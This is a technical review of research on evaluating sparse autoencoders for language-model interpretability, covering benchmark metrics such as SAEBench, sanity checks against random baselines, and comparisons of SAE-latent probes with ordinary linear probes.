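In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small models that predict moves in board games. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million games of Othello with random legal moves. Although the models receive only the list of moves, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier researchers had used linear probes to read the positions of the pieces from both models' activations. Nobody knows all the features of these models, but they clearly represent the state of the board.

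The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers. They then listed properties that a program can check, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 such properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), and Othello has 128. For chess they added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

Their first score, coverage, measures whether each property has a latent of its own. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a set fraction of its maximum. For each property, the researchers find the latent with the highest F1 score as a detector of that property, and then average these scores over all properties:

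coverage = (best F1 for property 1 + … + best F1 for property n) / n

The second score, board reconstruction, measures how well the position can be predicted from the latents together. The researchers use 1,000 games to identify latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever any latent identified for it is on, and compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

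Suppose one latent fires on half of the positions with a white knight on f3, a second fires on the other half, and neither fires anywhere else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the best F1 for this property is 0.67. Board reconstruction is still correct for this property every time, because one of the two latents fires whenever the knight is on f3. Feature splitting therefore lowers coverage but not board reconstruction.

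The team used both scores to test a training method called p-annealing, which changes the L1 penalty by first raising each latent's strength to a power p. This power starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 during training. Two latents at strength 1 always add 2 to the penalty. One latent at strength 2 also adds 2 at the start, but only 2^0.2, or about 1.15, at the end, so training increasingly favours a few strong latents. On both the old and new measures, the method did about as well as Gated SAEs, which take more compute to train and calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

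Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores depend on which properties researchers think to list. If the model tracks a property missing from the list, a latent for it adds nothing to the score. Board games also have unusually clear-cut properties. A knight is either on f3 or not, but few properties of ordinary text are so definite.

### A dictionary built from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, worked with English text instead, returning to GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task. They thank the SERI MATS program, as MATS was then called, in their acknowledgements. The model uses three attributes of each prompt: the indirect object ("Mary" in the earlier example), the repeated name ("John"), and which of the two comes first.

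From labelled prompts, the team built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for Mary as indirect object is the average activation over all prompts where she has that role, minus the overall average. If the overall average is (2, 1) and the average for Mary is (2.5, 1), her vector is (0.5, 0). The dictionary approximates any activation as

a ≈ overall average + vector for the indirect object + vector for the repeated name + vector for the order

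The supervised reconstruction has the same form as an SAE's, so the researchers could test both in the same way and use the supervised results as a practical upper limit for the SAE.

The team first tested approximation by replacing the outputs of the attention heads involved in the task with reconstructions and checking how much of the logit difference between the two names survived. They also removed the reconstruction and left only the average and the error, which should stop the model from doing the task. SAEs with an L1 penalty did well on both checks when trained on prompts from the task, but not when trained on general web text.

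For the control test, the researchers took two prompts that differed in one attribute and tried to turn the first prompt's activation into the second's by changing no more than two latents. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same token as it did with the second activation. They also recorded how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed, because an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by swapping the whole activation without separating the attributes.

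The L1 SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary here, and allowing more changes barely helped. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close to the ceiling. They did best when the researchers chose the latents that worked for a particular edit, rather than those whose firing best matched the attribute. The third test, interpretability, compared each latent's firing with groups of prompts a person could describe, such as those with Mary as the indirect object. Many latents had an F1 above 0.8, though Makelov and colleagues call this part exploratory.

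The good results on control came from SAEs trained only on sentences of this one type, and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, the same number as the attributes. The L1 SAEs that the team trained on general text, which is the normal practice, did worst at control. The method is also hard to extend to other tasks, because someone must first work out which attributes the model uses, as Wang's group had already done for this one. Testing against those attributes has an advantage over testing against a list of human concepts, which may be meaningful to people but play no part in the model's computation.

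### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, March 2025), a MATS project whose 15 authors included Bloom, Chanin and Nanda, combined several kinds of test. The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They argue that reconstruction and sparsity are not enough to judge an SAE, using the hypothetical example of one with infinite width and an L0 of 1. It could have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, but a researcher would learn nothing about the model from it.

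SAEBench has eight measures:

| Measure | Procedure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with reconstructions and compare the model's loss | Latents may mean nothing to a person |
| Autointerp | Have a language model describe a latent and predict where it fires | The model may not use the latent |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier on the few latents most related to a labelled concept | Only five datasets |
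| Absorption | Find first letters that the main latents miss | Only spelling |
| RAVEL | Swap latents to change one fact about an entity | Only chosen facts |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents for dangerous biology, then test knowledge | One usable test set on Gemma 2 2B |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Delete latents for an unwanted cue from a biased classifier's input | Only two datasets |
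| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete latents for one class and compare the damage across classifiers | Only two datasets |

RAVEL tests whether an SAE represents related facts in separate latents. Researchers move latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and look for a set of latents that makes the model place Paris in Japan while still naming French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

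SCR and TPP were new metrics. For SCR, suppose a classifier is meant to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier will partly learn gender. The researchers delete a fixed number of latents related to gender, 20 in their main results, and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. TPP starts with a separate classifier for each profession. If deleting 20 latents for nurses lowers the accuracy of the nurse classifier by 25 points and that of the others by 3, the gap is 22 points. A large gap suggests that the SAE represents different professions with different latents.

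Better reconstruction at the same L0 did not reliably improve scores on the other measures. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss and Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types. Yet Matryoshka SAEs performed best on five of the eight measures, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than SAEs trained with p-annealing but showed more absorption.

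ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the least loss, and all other types beat them on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. So reconstruction, one of the older measures, did separate the oldest design from its successors, but it was a poor guide to choosing among those successors, which is what researchers mostly used it for.

Making SAEs wider had mixed effects. Between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, autointerp and loss recovered generally improved, while absorption got worse for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR got worse for most types but improved for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting caused the decline in SCR, since a concept spread over many latents is harder to delete. They checked that the decline was not simply due to deleting a smaller share of a larger SAE.

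The best L0 also depended on the purpose. Low values often helped people interpret latents, while RAVEL and TPP scores were best above 400, a range few researchers use when training SAEs. The team suggests values from 50 to 150 as a compromise.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. The team thinks the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. That may be right, but the evidence for the advantage then comes from a single model. SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against one another, and the team says simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, so the top-ranked SAE may still be the wrong tool.

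### Counting latents by how often they fire

Autointerp scores can be high even when most of what an SAE does is hard to interpret. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised this problem in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, the March 2025 post that announced their team's change of priorities. They point out that researchers usually average the scores of randomly chosen latents, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens counts no more than one that almost never fires.

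In an extreme case, an SAE could use N latents to reconstruct an N-dimensional activation and all its other latents to detect particular pairs of words. If the word-pair latents greatly outnumber the rest, the average interpretability score is excellent, even though the N uninterpretable latents do nearly all the reconstruction.

The same thing can happen with a more ordinary SAE. Suppose it has 10,000 latents, of which 9,980 fire on one token in 1,000 and score 0.9. The other 20 fire on every second token and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.90. But a typical token activates about ten latents of each kind, so a person looking at that token could make sense of only half of them. The team's alternative weights each latent's score s by its firing frequency p:

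weighted score = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

For this SAE, the weighted score is 0.50.

The weighting changed how the team's SAEs compared. They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including JumpReLU SAEs with an extra penalty on latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens. Unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher. Weighted averages showed that nearly all SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose. The JumpReLU SAEs with the extra penalty did not follow this trend at high L0 and tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs. At lower L0, Gated SAEs seemed to do best.

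A reader of the post objected that several frequent latents might together represent a feature with more than one dimension. Each would then look meaningless on its own, and breaking them up would make the SAE worse. Smith and colleagues accept that this is plausible, and that their penalty may only split a hard-to-interpret latent into several rarer ones that are also hard to interpret.

Rare latents hardly affect the frequency-weighted score, so an SAE could represent unusual topics badly and still score almost as well. The team recommends reporting both averages.

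### Random models and random latents

A good score should also be hard to get by chance. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. The latents got automated interpretability scores similar to those of latents from SAEs trained on trained models.

A random transformer still tends to give the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a language model can accurately describe the text that activates it. But this description reveals nothing the model has learned. Agreement between separately trained SAEs is a better check here, since it fell sharply on Gerasimov and colleagues' random model.

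Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned. In another, the encoder directions stayed random while the decoder and the thresholds for firing learned. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. If the standard measures detect learned features, fully trained SAEs should score much higher than all three.

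Standard metrics often did not distinguish fully trained SAEs from versions with random or soft-frozen components. In the main tests, run on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 on autointerp, against 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. On SAEBench's probing test with a single latent, the SAE with a random decoder matched the trained one at 0.70, and the one with a random encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance.

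Most of the close results come from the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore still turn each latent a long way towards a real feature, so scores close to those of a fully trained SAE do not show that the latents are meaningless.

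The fully random decoder is a better control, and SAEs that used it did clearly worse than trained ones on some measures. A trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance in activations, compared with 58% for one with a random decoder. On RAVEL, trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, while those with a random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. In the indirect-object study, Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE with a random, fixed decoder was significantly worse at controlling the model.

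The probing result is harder to explain away. A random encoder's score of 0.65 matches what SAEBench reports for probes on raw dimensions of that layer, so the test leaves trained SAEs only a little room to do better. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current measures rather than a verdict on SAEs. They propose that anyone introducing a new type of SAE should first show that it clearly beats the random versions.

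### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could find features that the researchers had chosen. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active at a time on average, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

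These data are very crowded. By a rough calculation, the other active features disturb the reading of any one feature by about 0.44 of its strength, compared with about 0.21 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, which have 768 dimensions and about 34 active features. TopK succeeded at the first task, so crowding alone does not explain the other SAEs' poor results. Explaining two-thirds of the variance does not prove that an SAE has found the right features.

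Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intended their data as a minimum requirement, since a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Besides F1 scores, they measured how well the latents' directions matched those of the true features, pairing latents with features much as Paulo and Belrose had paired latents across SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite reconstructing the data relatively poorly, much as they had on SAEBench.

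Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the reverse pattern, improving reconstruction without recovering the true features. They pick one latent at a time, subtract its contribution, and look for the best latent for what remains. The extra flexibility of this method let them fit accidental overlaps between directions instead.

Known features also make it possible to test the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the suite that he had helped to write, again with support from MATS. He first ran its tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two SAEs must score before a single run of each can show a real difference:

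| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. SCR and TPP also had a more serious problem than noise. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With only 10 deleted, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs that Chanin tracked.

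He then trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data and compared their benchmark scores with how well their directions matched the true features. A useful benchmark should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this match does. Sparse probing mostly did, with rank correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on the concepts the SAEs could be expected to cover. TPP had a correlation of about zero with 10 latents deleted. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 deleted but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 deleted, an SAE made from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

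This undermines part of SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had done well on SCR and TPP. They still score well on sparse probing and RAVEL and still lead on the artificial data, so the broader finding that reconstruction is a poor guide to quality doesn't depend on the two discredited measures.

Small improvements are much harder to confirm. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds. The versions differed reliably on only 7 of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best with each seed. Researchers who compared similar designs with one training run each may often have chosen between them by chance.

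The audit's exact figures depend on how the artificial data were made. Across different versions of the data, the correlation for SCR with 10 deletions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A similar check of autointerp or RAVEL isn't possible, because artificial data have no words to describe. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. He found that the most reliable measure was the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which came from a study that compared SAE latents with ordinary probes.

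## Classifiers built on latents compared with simple probes

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected those 113 datasets to test SAEs on a practical task. Each dataset contains texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a message is spam. The researchers trained some classifiers on SAE latents and others on the model's raw activations, and found that the latents gave no consistent advantage. The work began as a two-week sprint in Nanda's MATS stream and was published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

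They chose classification because its results can be judged without knowing a model's true features. They argued that if latents match the concepts a model uses, latents should help with a real task that is hard to fake. An improvement would also have had practical value, because other researchers were already using probes to look for safety-relevant properties in activations.

### Why latents might have helped

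An activation vector in Gemma 2 9B, the study's main model, has about 3,500 numbers. With only ten labelled texts, many directions in that space separate the positive examples from the negative ones perfectly, most of them by chance. An SAE probe, a classifier trained on latents, has far fewer possible combinations if it is limited to 16 latents. If one of those latents corresponds to spam, that latent alone may be enough to detect spam.

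The same reasoning applies when positive examples are rare, because the few positives give a probe little to learn from even if negatives are plentiful. When some labels are wrong, a classifier with few inputs is less able to fit the errors. When the test texts differ from the training texts, a latent for the concept itself should still fire, whereas an ordinary probe may have learned a pattern specific to the training texts. The researchers expected no benefit when clean, balanced data was plentiful, because an SAE's encoding loses part of the activation.

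### How the researchers built the classifiers

The datasets vary widely in difficulty. Some labels record whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Others record whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Every dataset has at least 100 test examples, and the average is 1,945.

For each text, the researchers took the activation at the last token in layer 20 and passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE. They then calculated how much each latent differed between the two groups of training texts:

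difference = | average strength on positives − average strength on negatives |

They kept the k latents with the largest differences and trained an L1-regularized logistic regression on those alone. They used k = 16 for probes that a person could easily read and k = 128 for accuracy.

This way of choosing latents has a weakness because latents fire on different scales, as Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, which reused the method. Suppose one latent averages 12 on spam and 10 on other messages but ranges from 0 to 30 in both groups, while another is always 1 on spam and 0 on other messages. The rule prefers the first because its averages differ by 2 rather than 1, although the second separates the groups perfectly. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, the original study found that correcting for scale helped when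 k was below 32 but was unnecessary above that. The probes with 16 latents may therefore have been somewhat weaker than necessary.

In a preliminary run on all the datasets, probes did better with a larger k and with SAEs that had a higher L0, while width hardly mattered. The researchers therefore used the highest available L0 at each of three widths (16,000, 131,000 and 1 million) with two values of k, giving six SAE probes. They admit that choosing these settings by test results leaked a little information, which would have favoured the SAE probes if it had any effect.

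The raw activations had five methods:

- logistic regression, the usual linear probe, with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on a few principal components of the activations
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network

The researchers tried ten settings for each method. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five methods, so the more elaborate ones were not the main reason the baselines did well.

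The study used layer 20, however, where the baselines performed best, and this choice favoured them. A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that a concept might have its own latent only in some other layer. At layer 20, a probe on raw activations could still combine many weakly related features, while an SAE probe with 16 latents could not. Testing every method at several layers would have been fairer, but the study does not show how much this would change the results.

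### The quiver of arrows

With six SAE probes and 113 datasets, an SAE probe will do best on at least one dataset by luck. The researchers therefore tested whether someone who already had the five baseline methods would gain from adding SAE probes. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, where each method is an arrow.

Besides the training data, the comparison uses two separate sets of labelled examples. The researchers use the validation set to choose a method and the test set to measure how well that method works. They first pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC. Then they add the SAE probes to the options, pick again, and record the change in test AUC.

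Here is an invented example with two baselines and one SAE probe. The first number in each pair is the validation AUC and the second is the test AUC:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | SAE probe | Result without SAE probe | Result with SAE probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
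| C | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

On dataset A, the SAE probe does best on the validation set but worse on the test set, so adding it lowers test AUC. On dataset C, it would have done slightly better than logistic regression, but nobody could have known that in advance. The average change is about −0.003. Picking methods by test AUC instead would have given 0.88, 0.82 and 0.95 with the SAE probe included, an average gain of 0.01, but picking this way can never show a loss, however poor the added method is.

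The average change in this test tends to be small because the change is zero whenever a baseline does best on the validation set. Adding six probes at once also makes it more likely that the chosen probe did well by luck, which the researchers acknowledge could disadvantage SAEs. They therefore also compared the best SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe still had the lower average.

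### Results in each condition

In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the highest validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC, and the whole loss came from those 14 tasks. The researchers had not expected SAEs to help here, so the more important results are those from the difficult conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Average result |
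|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positives | Toolkits with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe and logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Shifted data | Test texts changed in 8 datasets | One SAE probe and logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

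The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data would have been misleading. If the validation set contained wrong labels, for instance, a method that had learned the errors might score highest.

In the difficult conditions, the test picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, so they had a chance to raise the average. But when there was very little data, many of these picks didn't show that the SAE probe was better. With three or fewer training examples, there was no separate validation set, so the researchers used the training score instead. Several methods often scored a perfect 1.0, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe. The results for the smallest training sets therefore show the effect of using an SAE probe by default, and the average still didn't improve.

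The test on shifted data was less favourable to SAEs than the other tests. It used an SAE with a width of 131,000 and an L0 of 114, because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents. An SAE of the same width with an L0 of 193 was available, and the researchers had already found that a higher L0 makes better probes. The replication on Llama 3.1 8B confirmed the results for standard conditions, scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, apart from a few datasets where SAE probes did well. But its SAE had an L0 of only 55, so the replication is weaker support than the main experiment on Gemma.

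### The "living room" latent in French

One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. The researchers trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested them on French translations. Latent 122774 had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French.

The researchers first suspected that the SAE probe was relying on irrelevant latents that happened to fit the English data. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the eight latents with the largest differences. OpenAI's o1 model then ranked the descriptions by relevance, putting the living-room latent first and one for laboratory equipment last. Using only the top latent instead of all eight raised the AUC in French by 0.024. The same procedure gave a gain of 0.052 on a question-and-answer dataset, but on a third dataset, about politicians, the probe needed all eight latents. These gains are small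 compared with a fall from 0.99 to 0.64, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause.

The second explanation was that the relevant latent itself did not transfer. The researchers had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured how strongly the latent fired on each. It fired most strongly in English and not at all in French. They had also found that a latent for "control group" did not fire on the Spanish, German or French translations. They attributed this to the Gemma Scope SAEs having been trained mainly on English text.

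Even the living-room latent's remaining 0.64 may have little to do with living rooms, because the latent for laboratory equipment scored 0.65 on the same French sentences. The researchers suspect either that the laboratory latent's description was wrong or that the French test set contained some accidental clue.

On the translated datasets, logistic regression on raw activations did much better than SAE probes, although it too had been trained only on English. The activations must therefore contain information about these phrases that carries over between languages, but the SAE probes did not use it. As with absorption, reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly would not reveal this failure. The description "mentions of living rooms" fits those texts but omits that they are all in English.

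### Combining information from several tokens

All the experiments so far used only the activation at the last token, where information is most concentrated for some tasks but not for others. In a long message, for example, an insult near the beginning may have little effect on that activation.

Anthropic researchers had reported a better result for SAEs using max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on these values to recognise harmful prompts about biology. On synthetic prompts, they did about as well as classifiers trained on raw activations, or slightly better. Their clearest advantage was on prompts in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and in encodings such as base64, where the AUC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for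 raw activations.

This seems to contradict the result for "living room", but the experiments differed. Anthropic trained its SAE largely on biology text, and its classifier used the whole prompt to recognise a broad topic instead of one phrase. On prompts written by people, the last token worked better than max-pooling, and in a larger model raw activations slightly outperformed latents. Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

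Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for the different conclusions. Anthropic studied a single task, which might be one of the few where SAE probes win. Or the baseline might have been too weak, because Anthropic also max-pooled each number in the raw activations. These numbers have no particular meaning individually, so taking their maximum can discard the feature needed for classification.

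The three-feature example from the beginning shows how this can happen. Feature 3 points along (−0.6, −0.8). If a text has two tokens, one with the activation (0, 0) and one that contains feature 3 at strength 1, the maximum of each coordinate over the two tokens is (0, 0), so feature 3 is lost. A latent for feature 3 would fire on the second token, and max-pooling would keep that activation.

A fairer baseline has to learn which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues built one with two learned directions, q and v. For the activation xₜ at token t, q determines how much weight the token gets and v determines how strongly it counts as evidence for a positive label:

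weight of token t = exp(q · xₜ) / (exp(q · x₁) + exp(q · x₂) + … + exp(q · xₙ))

score = the sum over all tokens of weight × (v · xₜ)

Suppose a text has three tokens with q · x values of 0, 0 and 2, and v · x values of −1, −1 and 3. The weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the score is about 2.15. A plain average of the v · x values would be 0.33. The weighted method is called attention pooling and resembles a single attention head. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that something like it might help both kinds of classifier.

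The comparison came out differently depending on which side could use several tokens:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Share of datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last row, the researchers used validation scores to choose between the options on each side. Most of the apparent gain from max-pooled latents therefore came from using more of the text, which a probe on raw activations can also do.

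The percentages rest on few cases. The paper describes the sample as 60 random datasets but lists results for 46, and the three rates correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46. The exact size of the drop from 9 wins to 4 is therefore uncertain. On many of the datasets, almost every method scored above 0.99, which leaves little to distinguish them. Some of the others give a better idea of the differences:

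| Task | Raw activations, last token | Best SAE probe, last token | Best SAE probe, pooled | Raw activations, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.933 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Neither entailment nor contradiction | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

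On hate speech, pooled latents appear to beat the last-token baseline but not attention pooling. On happy tweets and entertainment news, they slightly outperform both. On the last task, which concerns the logical relation between two sentences, pooling over latents reduces performance. SAE probes can thus be competitive on some topics where evidence is spread through a text, but these results give little reason to expect a large advantage.

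### Newer SAE designs

The researchers also tested whether SAEs had at least become a better basis for classifiers over time. They compared eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. The SAEs came from SAEBench, had a width of 16,000, and were all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each design, they averaged the test AUC over the datasets and took the best result among the available L0 values.

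Newer designs did slightly better in standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant. There were hints of a similar small improvement in the difficult conditions. These results agree with SAEBench's finding that better reconstruction often doesn't improve performance on other tasks. They don't rule out a small benefit from newer designs, which would be hard to detect because results varied much more between datasets than between designs.

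### From a favourable post to a negative paper

The same researchers had at first reached almost the opposite conclusion. In a post after the two-week sprint, they reported results on more than 60 datasets and recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. SAE probes had beaten the baselines in 27% of cases across all training sizes, and in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 examples. They did better still with wrong labels, winning on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of the labels were wrong and on more than 60% at higher noise levels.

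Part of the change came from asking a different question. The paper's quiver test measured whether a person could tell in advance when to use SAE probes, and on average they could not. A method can win fairly often and still be worse on average. Suppose an SAE probe's AUC is 0.02 higher than the alternative's on three of ten datasets and 0.02 lower on the other seven. It wins 30% of the time, but using it everywhere lowers the average AUC by 0.008. The post had already warned that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses with small training sets.

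In the original test on scarce data, the researchers picked the best baseline for each dataset by its test score. This made the comparison harder for SAEs, so weak baselines were not the problem there. Better baselines mattered more in the test with several tokens and in the search for dataset errors, which a later section covers. In both cases, SAEs looked promising until the researchers improved the baselines. They say they had wanted SAEs to succeed and had been misled by early results several times.

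The reversal on wrong labels is harder to explain. The post used 100 latents from an SAE with a width of 1 million, and trained the probe with an L2 penalty. The paper used 128 latents from an SAE with a width of 16,000, an L1 penalty and more datasets, and it doesn't test which of these changes mattered. Its SAE probe did better than logistic regression on many individual datasets with wrong labels, but not on average. The paper's conclusion is therefore less secure for wrong labels than for scarce data, where the larger comparison included several SAEs.

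### Replies and later results

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) disagreed most directly, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic language. They used all the latents instead of selecting a few. They added up each latent's activations over the whole text, then set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0.

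The SAE classifiers reached a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) above 0.8 and often beat probes on raw activations. For toxic language in several languages, they scored between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the probes. The difference remained with a tenth of the training data. However, the probes used only the last token, while the SAE classifiers used the whole text. The same imbalance had made max-pooled latents look better than they were.

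Kantamneni and colleagues tested one part of the method, converting latents to zeros and ones, and found that it made their SAE probes worse. But they used 128 latents and took each one's maximum over tokens, whereas Gallifant and colleagues used every latent and summed over tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the conversion doesn't help in general, but it doesn't test the full method. That would require comparing the full set of summed latents with attention pooling on the same safety datasets.

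Gallifant and colleagues' results are also less favourable across languages than within one language. Classifiers trained on English lost 15 to 20% of their F1 score in other languages. Across all transfers, the full set of latents had the highest peak scores, but a few latents chosen by mean difference scored better on average and varied less. Gallifant and colleagues leave open how much of their disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues comes from the tasks and how much from how the latents were selected.

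*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also tested shifted data, in a study of whether Gemma 2 represents that a question is answerable. Probes on the residual stream did better than latents on data like their training data, but neither approach was consistently better on four other datasets. This suggests that the large failure on translated phrases may not be typical of every shift, though it doesn't show an advantage for SAEs. A later section describes a further test of this kind, DeepMind's probes for harmful intent.

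The strongest positive claim comes from Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in it. Its report *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that detects personal information for AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The classifiers were trained on synthetic data but had to work on real data, where SAE probes did much better than other probes. Goodfire also reports an advantage on noisy text and non-English text. The use is realistic, and SAEs possibly help with it. But it is a single task, and Bricken and colleagues found no such advantage when they moved from synthetic prompts to human-written ones.

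Tyagi and Heimersheim's study, which the Pivotal Research Fellowship supported, also used synthetic data. They asked whether a probe trained on only a handful of examples of misbehaviour could detect it. This setting is more imbalanced than the MATS study's, where at least 5% of examples were positive. When they trained probes on one to ten positive examples from a spam dataset, using 1,750 negatives instead of an equal number of each class raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average.

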